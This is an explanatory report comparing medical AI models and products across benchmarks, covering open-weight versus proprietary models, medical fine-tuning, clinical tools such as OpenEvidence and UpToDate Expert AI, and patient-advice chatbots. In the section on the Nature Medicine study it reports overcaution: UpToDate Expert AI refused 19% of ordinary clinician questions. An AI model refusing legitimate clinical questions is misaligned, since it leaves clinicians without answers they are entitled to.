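| GlobMed-Bench | Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77.25% | gpt-oss-120B, 74.74% | 2.5 points |
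| Medmarks, checkable answers | Win rate | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 0.663 | GLM 4.7, 0.620 | 0.043 |
| Medmarks, open-ended tasks | Win rate | GPT-5.2, 0.639 | Baichuan-M3, 0.568 | 0.071 |
| LiveMedBench | Rubric score | GPT-5.2, 39.2% | Baichuan-M3, 25.6% | 13.6 points |

The measures differ, and win rates depend on which models are included, so the sizes of the gaps are hard to compare across rows.

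The tie in MedHELM was between two individual models, R1 and o3-mini, so it doesn't show that open-weight and proprietary models performed equally well as groups. Llama 3.3, the only other open-weight model in the main comparison, won 30% of its pairings, while the proprietary Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%. R1 scored higher than o3-mini for communicating with patients (0.89 to 0.84) but lower for clinical decision support (0.70 to 0.77).

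On GlobMed-Bench, the 12 proprietary models scored between 54.60% and 77.25%. The open-weight models ranged from about 15% to 74.74%, and only gpt-oss-120B (74.74%), R1 (74.56%) and Llama 4 Maverick (71.94%) passed 70%. A typical open-weight model is therefore well behind the proprietary ones, though the best open-weight models beat some of them.

In Medmarks, the five proprietary models ranked highest on questions with checkable answers, but the open-weight GLM 4.7 scored only 0.004 below the fifth, GPT-5.2. Warner and colleagues ran each open-weight model on a single machine with up to eight Nvidia H100 processors, and they did not include any DeepSeek models. The ranking therefore compares some of the strongest proprietary models with open-weight models of limited size. Including the largest open-weight models might narrow the gap.

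In the four benchmarks, open-weight models were close behind proprietary ones on exam-style tasks in early 2026. None of the benchmarks includes a GPT-6 or DeepSeek-V4 model, so they don't show whether that has changed since.

### Why the gap is small on one benchmark and large on another

When several models score around 90% on an exam, there is little room for a gap between open-weight and proprietary ones, even if they differ more on harder work. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models score about 92 on medical exams. On BRIDGE, a benchmark of text from real records and consultations, the best model reached only 44.8%.

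Scores differ more between models on open-ended tasks, but proprietary models don't consistently beat open-weight ones. In Medmarks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from first place on tasks with checkable answers to eighth of 12 on open-ended tasks. The open-weight models Baichuan-M3, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B all ranked above both Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern was similar in LiveMedBench, where GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, GPT-5.1 38.5% and Grok 4.1 28.3%, while gpt-oss-120B, at 25.0%, was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.0%, though it was about a year old by then. Most of the gap on written answers is between OpenAI's proprietary models and the other models.

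The grading may exaggerate OpenAI's lead. LiveMedBench uses the rubric design and judge from OpenAI's HealthBench, and OpenAI's models may have learned to write answers that score well under this scheme. In a check on 50 cases, the judge also agreed with physicians less (macro F1 of 0.76) than the two physicians agreed with each other (0.89). However, Medmarks added a second judge from Google or xAI on almost all of its open-ended benchmarks and still ranked GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 first and second, so the judge is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

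Some open-weight models can fall further behind proprietary ones on recent cases. Of the 38 models in LiveMedBench, 32 scored lower on cases that postdate their training data than on the full set. Yan and colleagues then tested six of them on cases from January 2026, first without help and then with retrieval from medical sources. Scores are percentages.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with retrieval |
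|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (proprietary) | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 (proprietary) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan-M3 (open-weight) | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 (open-weight) | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B (open-weight) | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-14B scored more than 6 points lower on the new cases, but Baichuan-M3 and gpt-oss-120B dropped less than GPT-5.2 did. The newness of the cases therefore explains why some open-weight models fall further behind on them, but not why the best open-weight models trail GPT-5.2 by about 14 points.

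Yan and colleagues attribute the drops partly to contamination, though the January cases may have been harder. Retrieval recovered about two-thirds of GLM-4.5's loss and all of Qwen3-14B's, which suggests these models mainly lacked up-to-date knowledge.

Four of the 12 languages in GlobMed-Bench are Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, which have little text for developers to train on. Nearly all 56 models did markedly worse in these languages than in English, so an average over all 12 is a poor guide for a hospital that works in only one. Yang and colleagues trained several small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on medical text in all 12 languages. Average scores rose by nearly 40%, and some scores in languages with little training text more than tripled. Small models therefore do worse in these languages partly because they lack suitable training data, which users of open-weight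 models can supply.

Finally, the comparison depends on how much reasoning researchers allow. Yang and colleagues set GPT-5 to "minimal" reasoning, and it scored 75.98%, below the older and smaller o4-mini at 77.22%. With more reasoning, GPT-5 would probably have scored higher and widened the gap between proprietary and open-weight models. In Medmarks, the win rate of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.552 at low reasoning effort to 0.577 at medium and 0.587 at high. That increase is most of the gap between the best open-weight model and the best proprietary model on the same tasks.

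### Size, compression and cost

Larger open-weight models usually score higher. In Medmarks, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had an average win rate of 0.37 on questions with checkable answers, compared with 0.55 for models with more than 40 billion. But training and reasoning can make up for a large difference in size. Qwen3 4B Thinking slightly outscored Hermes 4 70B, an older design with more than 17 times as many parameters.

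Users can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, a form of compression called quantisation. Qwen3 30B has about 30 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up

30 billion × 16 bits = 60 gigabytes

Compressed to 4 bits, the models take up 15 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. Warner and colleagues found almost no loss in performance at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the win rate of the version without extended reasoning fell from 0.532 to 0.525, with slightly lower scores on most benchmarks. Compression saved memory but little time: the full test took 13.4 processor hours at 4 bits and 14.3 at 16. Other research they cite found larger losses below 4 bits and in smaller models.

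The cost of an answer depends heavily on how many tokens a model generates before giving it. Warner and colleagues estimated the cost of running each open-weight model on all the questions with checkable answers, at $2 an hour for each H100 GPU.

| Open-weight model | Win rate | H100 hours | Total cost | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 (8-bit) | 0.620 | 469 | $937 | $0.0077 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 403 | $806 | $0.0066 |
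| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.587 | 39 | $78 | $0.0006 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 0.577 | 5.5 | $11 | $0.0001 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.559 | 29 | $58 | $0.0005 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.520 | 2.8 | $6 | Under $0.0001 |

GLM 4.7 used 85 times as much processor time as gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, for a win rate only 0.043 higher. It wrote more than 2,700 tokens per question, over five times as many as GPT-5.2, and cost more per question than the cheapest proprietary models. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 also wrote long chains of reasoning and cost about ten times as much per question as the others. The team did not have time to tune the software for every open-weight model, so some of the figures in the table may be too high.

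The most expensive of the nine models in MedHELM was R1, an open-weight model. MedHELM estimated that running the full set of benchmarks cost $1,850 for R1, $1,761 for o3-mini and $805 for GPT-4o mini. These are upper limits, because they assume that every answer was as long as the settings allowed.

Published claims about cost often leave out the hardware. Huang and colleagues list R1 and Llama 3 as having potentially no direct cost, but only the download is free. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* puts DeepSeek's price at about $0.28 per million input tokens, between 9 and 24 times cheaper than GPT-4o, and adds that local use also solves the privacy problem. But the per-token price applies when another company hosts the model, so a hospital that keeps its data in-house would pay for its own machines instead.

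### Privacy, fixed versions and upkeep

Hospitals are drawn to open-weight models mainly for privacy, but staff lose that privacy if they use the developer's website. According to *DeepSeek in Healthcare*, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app because of how it handled personal data, and security researchers found exposed chat histories. A proprietary service can be more private. The ten-hospital study used business versions of ChatGPT and Copilot, which by default keep users' text out of training. DeepSeek's service had no business version, so the researchers had to switch off data sharing manually.

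For researchers, a fixed version may matter more, since nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a test of GPT-5.6 once the company has retired it. Researchers can save a copy of an open-weight model, but to repeat a result closely they also need the original prompts, reasoning effort, level of compression and software. In clinical use, a fixed model becomes outdated because it lacks guidelines published after its training. Retrieval can supply them, but someone has to keep the document collection current.

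Open weights also let a hospital adapt a model to its own work. This can help a lot with narrow tasks. For example, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to extract details from Japanese case reports, and it outperformed BERT. Gaige notes that proprietary models are harder to tailor, but their developers run the service and provide support, and the models have so far been easier to connect to electronic health records.

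Without that support, the hospital needs its own staff and hardware. At the $2 rate that Warner and colleagues assumed, a machine with eight H100s running all year would cost about $140,000, whether or not anyone used it. That machine has 640 gigabytes of processor memory, too little for R1's 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The hospital would have to compress the model further or add a second machine.

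Smaller models avoid this expense but do much worse. The MedHELM team tested three that might suit a hospital with limited resources: Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-3.5-mini and MedGemma 4B. The models scored between 1% and 9% on medical calculations and between 19% and 41% on licensing-style questions. Phi-3.5-mini fitted on the team's local hardware but left too little memory for the long patient histories in some tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that a shortage of graphics memory also slowed Llama 3 70B, which took 3.2 minutes per case on their workstation, longer than any other model.

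The published scores of R1 or GLM 4.7 are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would perform at a hospital with one modest server. The hospital would need to test the model that fits on that server, at the compression it plans to use. Such a model may be good enough for extracting facts from notes, especially after fine-tuning. For written clinical advice, LiveMedBench suggests that an open-weight model would score at least 13 points lower than GPT-5.2, and the gap would probably be larger for a small model.

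## Do models and products made for medicine beat general ones?

Medical training usually improves a model, at least on exam-style questions. However, no medical model beat the best general-purpose models in the broad comparisons from early 2026. Clinical AI products are harder to judge because one large study found them worse than general models and another found them better.

Google built MedGemma 27B from Gemma 3 27B, and the medical training raised the win rate from 0.461 to 0.502 on the Medmarks questions with checkable answers. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 0.663 on the same questions. The training helped, but a hospital free to use either MedGemma or Gemini would do better with Gemini. Neither comparison applies to a product such as OpenEvidence, which is more than a language model.

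### How developers make a medical model

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe three kinds of medical training, which developers often combine.

Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-word prediction, using medical papers, guidelines or patient records. EHR-R1, for example, was trained on the records of 3.5 million patients. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions with worked answers. Answers from doctors are expensive, so many developers get a stronger general model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, to write the answers instead. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. AlphaMed was trained this way on multiple-choice medical questions, because a program can mark them.

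Many medical models have been trained on questions much like those in the tests. One early model, Clinical Camel, had 4,000 MedQA questions in its training data. A higher MedQA score after such training is a real improvement on that test, but it may not carry over to other medical work.

### Does medical training improve a given model?

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, such as Meditron-70B with Llama 2 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B with Llama 3 70B. Nearly all of the medical text models failed to improve consistently on their base models. The paper also shows that a study can exaggerate a medical model's advantage by using the same prompt and examples for every model and not testing for statistical significance. A prompt that happens to suit the medical model makes the base model look worse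 than it is.

An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), added questions based on real clinical notes. The medical models were not significantly better than general ones at working out what an abbreviation meant in a hospital note. On other questions about notes, most medical models showed little or no improvement over general ones when the prompt included three worked examples. Three examples are generally enough to get even a model without instruction tuning to answer in the right format, so any lead a medical model has without examples may come partly from answering in the right format.

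Those models were built on Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. Warner and colleagues tested newer pairs for Medmarks and found gains in most of them. The table gives win rates.

| Base model | Medical model | Checkable answers: base | Checkable answers: medical | Open-ended tasks: base | Open-ended tasks: medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | – | – |
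| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | – | – |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 | – | 0.476 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 | 0.516 | 0.568 |

The figures for Ling Flash and AntAngelMed come from the paper's text and its full list of models. A shorter table in the same paper gives 0.487 and 0.489, which would leave almost no gain. Several other models' figures also differ slightly between the two tables, so the shorter one may come from an earlier calculation.

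Baichuan-M2's lead over Qwen2.5 32B combines the effects of medical training and learning to reason, because only Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model. Baichuan-M3 and Qwen3 235B Thinking are a fairer pair because both are reasoning models. In that pair, medical training made almost no difference on questions with checkable answers but gave a clear lead on open-ended tasks. It also meant less computing time. Baichuan-M3 needed 241 processor hours for the checkable questions and Qwen3 needed 403, because Qwen3 wrote much longer chains of reasoning.

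The gains are modest beside the differences between general models. MedGemma 27B's win rate of 0.502 matches that of Qwen3 8B with reasoning, a general model less than a third of its size. A newer general model can also erase the advantage. Baichuan-M2 beat its base model comfortably, but the later Qwen3 30B Thinking scored 0.559 on checkable answers, just above Baichuan-M2's 0.552. Baichuan-M2 still led on open-ended tasks, 0.476 to 0.413.

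### From exams to hospital records

Ren and colleagues checked whether gains on exams carry over to real patients' records. They compared 13 medical models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with their base models on eight existing multiple-choice tests and then on MR-Bench, a new benchmark. They built MR-Bench from 1,000 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the American database used to train ClinicalBERT.

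MR-Bench has two tasks, each with eight options, more than one of which may be correct. In the first, the model reads a patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the prescription list, then chooses what is missing from the list. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact dangerously with the right one. In the second, the model reads the diagnoses and history and chooses the procedures the patient had. The wrong options are procedures that other patients had.

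On the exam-style tests, 12 of the 13 medical models beat their base models, by 4% to 19% in relative terms. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have had faulty parameter files. On MR-Bench, the results depended much more on the base model. The table shows average accuracy for six of the 13, with an unmodified general model for comparison.

| Medical model | Base model | Exams: base | Exams: medical | MR-Bench: base | MR-Bench: medical |
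|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% | 51.6% | 37.1% | 26.9% |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% | 59.8% | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% | 58.4% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 57.8% | 28.5% | 37.3% |
| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 61.3% | 28.5% | 39.7% |
| MedS³-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 58.5% | 28.5% | 43.3% |
| None | Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | – | 43.6% | – |

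The two HuatuoGPT models are the most informative because they had the same kind of medical training on different base models. That training added almost nine points to Llama's MR-Bench score and less than one to Qwen's. All nine medical models built on Llama improved on MR-Bench, but none quite matched the score of Qwen3-8B, which has no medical training.

Ren and colleagues conclude that training data drawn from exams or written by other models may not prepare a model for real records. They point to models that scored higher on exams but lower on MR-Bench. Apart from the faulty one, only MedGemma-4B and m1-7B fit this pattern, and m1-7B's drop of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance with 1,000 cases. MedGemma-4B's drop of 10 points is too large to be chance. It was concentrated in the procedure task, where accuracy fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. The format may be part of the reason, since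 exam questions have a single right answer and a model trained on them may learn to pick only one.

The medically trained Llama models' gains are also hard to attribute to medical content alone, because several of these models learned to reason step by step during their medical training, and Llama 3.1 8B had no such training. A fair test would compare them with a Llama model given the same amount of reasoning training on non-medical problems.

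Training can also make a model worse at tasks the training didn't target. AlphaMed scored 29.4% on a Chinese-language test, compared with 42.5% for the Llama model it was built from, although AlphaMed did better on the other seven tests.

### Do medical models beat the best general ones?

In LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues scored the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, at 25.6% and GPT-5.2 at 39.2%. The gap was smallest in factual accuracy, where Baichuan-M3 failed 44% of the criteria and GPT-5.2 failed 38%. The failure rates were 64% and 50% for completeness, and 67% and 50% for communication. Baichuan-M3 seems to lack general skill in writing complete, clear answers more than it lacks medical facts.

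Yan and colleagues overstate their results when they write that general models "consistently outperform" medical ones, because only OpenAI's GPT models and Grok 4.1 scored higher than the medical model Baichuan-M3. Yan and colleagues suggest that general models do better because they are larger and have more varied training. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose Qwen3-14B scored 15.4%, while MedGemma 27B, a medical model about twice its size, scored 5.9%.

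General models also led on the other benchmarks. In Medmarks, Baichuan-M3 came third of 12 on open-ended tasks, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, and eighth on tasks with checkable answers. On MR-Bench, GPT-5 averaged 64.1% and the best small medical model averaged 43.3%, but the comparison is uneven because Ren and colleagues tested no large medical models.

A medical model may still be the best choice for a hospital that has to run its own model, since Baichuan-M3 led the open-weight models on written answers. But the hospital should compare any medical model with the newest general model that fits the same hardware, not only with the base model it was built from.

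### The *Nature Medicine* study of clinical products

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath and colleagues. They tested two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. UpToDate is a long-established reference work for doctors, and Expert AI is its chatbot. The journal also released the *Peer Review File*, with the reviewers' objections and the team's replies.

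The first of the study's three stages used 500 MedQA exam questions, and the second used 500 single-question prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based test. The general models scored higher in both, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on HealthBench.

For the third stage, the team took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its private version of GPT during ordinary work. The team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, to the comparison. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received ratings from three of the 12, on a scale of 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings.

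The table shows the average ratings and how often each system refused to answer. The last column counts the problems that raters described in optional notes on low-scoring answers, leaving out refusals.

| System | Average rating | Refusals | Problems noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 33 |
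| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 20 |

Each of the 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. They agreed much less about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, so the averages are more reliable than any one rating. The clinicians did not flag significantly more harmful content or invented statements in any one system's answers than in the others'.

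The two products seem to have fallen behind for different reasons. UpToDate refused almost a fifth of the questions. If those refusals counted towards its average and raters gave each one the lowest score on every scale, the average for its other answers would be

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 ≈ 3.68

That would put it level with Gemini. If the refusals averaged 2 instead, the figure would be 3.44, slightly below Claude's. The notes are consistent with this, because outside its refusals UpToDate had about as many noted problems as GPT-5.2. A refusal doesn't help a doctor who needs an answer, but it is a different fault from a bad answer.

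OpenEvidence answered nearly everything, and its lowest rating was for clarity (2.84). Raters called its answers disorganised 13 times, but they also noted missing clinical content 15 times and missing safety information 12 times, so Vishwanath and colleagues are only partly right to describe its weakness as "communication, not knowledge". Raters noted only four factual errors, about the same as for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

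### What the reviewers objected to

The first version of the study relied on MedQA and HealthBench and had no ratings from clinicians. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, and GPT-5 came first. One reviewer called this circular because OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader and the winning model.

Vishwanath and colleagues replied by adding the 100 real questions and replacing GPT-4.1 as the judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Scores can depend heavily on the judge. Ren and colleagues found that the same HealthBench answers scored 0.247 when judged by GPT-4.1 and 0.420 when judged by GPT-4.1 mini. But the new panel consists of the three general models being compared, so each votes on its own answers, while the clinical products have no vote. The reviewer pointed out that the problem remained, and the team agreed to treat the clinicians'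 ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

The same reviewer objected that the team had typed questions into the products' web pages but reached the general models through their APIs, which can change the answers. The team replied that they had no alternative because the products offered no public API. They declined to trim the answers to a common length and format, because layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is reasonable for judging the products as sold, but the study can't separate the quality of the medical content from that of the presentation.

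Another objection was that two products can't represent a whole category. In response, the team removed the statistical tests that compared the products as a group with the general models as a group, and kept only comparisons between individual systems. The published title still refers to "Specialized Clinical AI Tools" in general.

The reviewers also raised the risk of contamination. The 100 hospital questions address this risk well because they were never public, and the same three models led on them.

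Timing is another weakness. Between the two versions, the team replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models, which they queried in February 2026, but kept the products' MedQA and HealthBench answers from September and November 2025. This gave the general models an advantage of three to five months in the first two stages. It doesn't affect the third stage, because all six systems answered the hospital questions in February 2026.

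The source of those questions may also explain some of UpToDate's refusals. Clinicians had chosen to put them to a general chatbot, so some may be requests that a medical reference product was never meant to handle.

### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *First, do NOHARM*. The current version, which reports tests from 2026, compares 20 general-purpose and medical models with four clinical products on 1,100 tasks. These are 100 cases and 1,000 variants with physician-approved changes to details that should not affect the advice.

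The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. For each case, eight general models suggested good and bad actions a doctor might take. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 possible actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher, which the doctor should take, is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower, which the doctor should avoid, is an error of commission.

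The main score is an F1 in which serious errors count for more. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose the right plan for a patient has three parts: stopping a dangerous drug (24), ordering a blood test (8) and explaining what to watch for (1). A model that recommends the first and third, and nothing harmful, covers 25 of the 33 points. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.76 and its F1 is 0.86. A model that recommends the second and third also gets two of the three parts right, but it covers only 9 points and its F1 is 0.43.

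In one real case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead cautiously, after giving her other drugs to prevent a reaction.

Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical products had the lowest error rates and did not differ significantly from one another. As a group, they also had a higher F1 than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best open-weight model, taken together. The clinical products' scores also fell less when the details of a case changed.

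Prompting for a complete plan improved the general models' results but worsened those of the clinical products, probably because the suppliers' hidden instructions already include that request. The clinical products still did better than the general models under all three prompts that Wu and colleagues tried.

Gemini models graded each answer by matching it to the list of actions. They agreed with physicians (kappa of 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.78). A bias towards general models would have put the clinical products at a disadvantage, so it can't explain their lead. However, the grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, which favours systems that state every action. When Wu and colleagues tested a penalty for long answers, the ranking barely changed.

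The choice of products is a bigger concern. The team asked several companies for API access and ran the main tests on the products it could get access to. Companies that expect to do well may be more willing to agree, so the four products may not be typical.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical products | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI | Four products, not named in the main text |
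| Access to the products | Web page | API |
| Dates of testing | September 2025 to February 2026 | May to June 2026 |
| Questions | Exam questions, HealthBench prompts and 100 questions from clinicians | 100 specialist consultations, each with 10 variants |
| Main evidence | Clinicians' ratings of correctness, completeness, safety and clarity | Harm-weighted score for recommended and omitted actions |
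| Ahead | General models | Clinical products |

Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. Clarity is one of the four rating scales in the *Nature Medicine* study, but NOHARM doesn't score it, so a cluttered answer loses no points there as long as it includes the right actions. Leaving out clarity would help a product like OpenEvidence. If its overall rating is a plain average of the four scales, its average without clarity is about 3.37, closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them.

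Scoring can't explain all the differences between the studies, because their findings on omissions also seem to conflict. In NOHARM, the clinical products left out the fewest important actions, but in the *Nature Medicine* study, raters noted missing content more often than any other problem in OpenEvidence's answers.

The way the products were accessed may explain some of that. Wu and colleagues also tested a range of products by hand on the 100 original cases. Every product with both results did worse by hand than through the API. The manual tests were done a few weeks earlier, so updates could explain the difference, but a product's API may also give fuller answers than its web page. Doctors use the web page, so the API results may overstate how well the products perform for them.

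Access to search may have affected these comparisons. Vishwanath and colleagues turned on search for the general models, which gave those models one of the main advantages of a clinical product. Wu and colleagues describe search only as a feature of the clinical products. If their general models had to answer from memory, their comparison partly measures the benefit of search.

The products may also differ. A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study noticed that it conflicted with an earlier version of NOHARM, in which a specialised system narrowly beat the best general one. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by citing NOHARM as a reminder that their tests might miss clinical risk, but they did not try to explain the opposite ranking. Settling the matter would require testing the same products and general models on both sets of questions, by web page and by API, with search on and off.

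Neither study shows whether doctors make better decisions with a clinical product than with a general chatbot. Wu and colleagues came closest, in a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians scored higher when they had GPT-5.4, or could use any resource they liked, than without AI. But when they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Even with AI, they scored below the leading models alone, so a better product would improve care only if doctors acted on more of its advice.

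## How do chatbots from different developers differ when patients ask for advice?

No developer's chatbot consistently gives the best advice to patients. Small studies rank different chatbots first, and the same version can rank first in one comparison and last in another. A larger study, with 222 questions, found differences big enough to affect patients' safety. However, when members of the public used one of three models to decide what was wrong and where to get help, their results differed little between models.

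### Four studies, four results

Four studies published in 2026 compared ChatGPT with DeepSeek and either Gemini or Claude. All four teams collected answers from the chatbots' public versions between March and July 2025. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

*A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (Böyük, Gün and colleagues, 2026) used questions based on European guidelines for high blood pressure, many of which a doctor would be more likely to ask than a patient. *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults* (Bayala, Ouedraogo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for short messages encouraging people with chronic conditions to exercise. *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used questions about heart and artery disease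 in English and Chinese. *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues, 2026) used common questions about emergency care.

| Study | Questions | Raters | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böyük and colleagues | 75 | Two cardiologists | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | No significant difference in accuracy: Gemini 60.0%, DeepSeek 58.7%, ChatGPT 49.3% |
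| Bayala and colleagues | 13 messages, one per condition | A geriatrician and a sports physician | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | Claude ahead for accuracy: 4.58 out of 5, against 4.08 for ChatGPT and 3.31 for DeepSeek |
| Li and colleagues | 25, each asked five times in each language | Three cardiologists | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini (no version given) | DeepSeek ahead: 96% good answers, against 84% for ChatGPT and 48% (English) or 68% (Chinese) for Gemini |
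| Gerhardinger and colleagues | 15 | Eight clinicians | ChatGPT "v3.5", DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro | ChatGPT ahead: chosen as best 60% of the time, against 23% for DeepSeek and 17% for Gemini |

DeepSeek-R1 was tested in three of these studies and ranked first, second and last. The subject might explain some of this, since a model could answer questions about arteries better than questions about exercise. But raters' standards also differed greatly. The cardiologists in the blood pressure study found bias or misinformation in 67% of GPT-4o's answers, while both raters in the exercise study gave every GPT-4o message full marks for containing nothing invented.

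The individual results are also weaker than they look. In the exercise study, Claude led for accuracy and ChatGPT for clarity, but the two did not differ significantly across all five rating scales (p = 0.31). Both raters gave every ChatGPT message 5 for clarity and every Claude message 4, so they may have been reacting to each chatbot's general style more than to individual messages.

In the heart disease study, a "good" answer needed at least 10 out of 12 points for accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding. The average scores for the English answers add up to about 10.5 for ChatGPT and 9.5 for Gemini. Because the cut-off fell between these totals, a one-point difference led to 84% of ChatGPT's answers being rated good, compared with 48% of Gemini's. On a lower standard for accuracy alone, 97% of the results passed.

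The eight clinicians in the emergency study barely agreed when they rated the answers for completeness, empathy, clarity and length, with agreement scores from −0.18 to 0.05, where 0 is about what chance would produce. The ratings covered the three chatbots' answers together, so the scores don't directly measure agreement about which answer was best, but they are a reason to be cautious about the 60%.

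In the blood pressure study, the 11-point gap in accuracy between Gemini and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance with 75 questions, though the two may still differ. The only statistically significant difference was in consistency, or whether a chatbot's answers to related questions fitted together. Gemini passed on 66.7% of questions and ChatGPT on 46.7%. The overall p-value for consistency was 0.032, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five qualities tested.

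### Do training methods explain the rankings?

Bayala and colleagues suggest that Claude was more accurate because Anthropic trained it on human feedback, and that DeepSeek came last because its developer applied this method less strictly. In contrast, Li and colleagues ranked the same model, DeepSeek-R1, first, and suggest that it did well partly because its developer relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

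Neither team tested its explanation. A test would need versions of one model that differ only in how they were trained, because comparing finished products can't separate the effects of training methods from those of size, training data, hidden instructions or search. Human feedback is also a poor explanation for Claude's lead over ChatGPT, because OpenAI had used the same method on GPT-3 years earlier.

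Bayala and colleagues also credit Claude's larger context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The window's size is very unlikely to have mattered, because the prompt was a short paragraph that did not include the exercise guidelines and the reply was limited to 150 words.

Böyük and colleagues list training data and other design choices as possible reasons for the difference in consistency, but note that developers don't publish enough detail to identify the cause.

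### Do newer versions show a clearer pattern?

Newer versions of ChatGPT have done well in several studies. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.63 out of 3 for accuracy, ahead of DeepSeek at 2.41 and Gemini at 1.49. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of answers about wrist injuries, reports that ChatGPT 5.5 and the search-based chatbot Perplexity each answered 11 questions without errors. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made errors in four of 11 answers.

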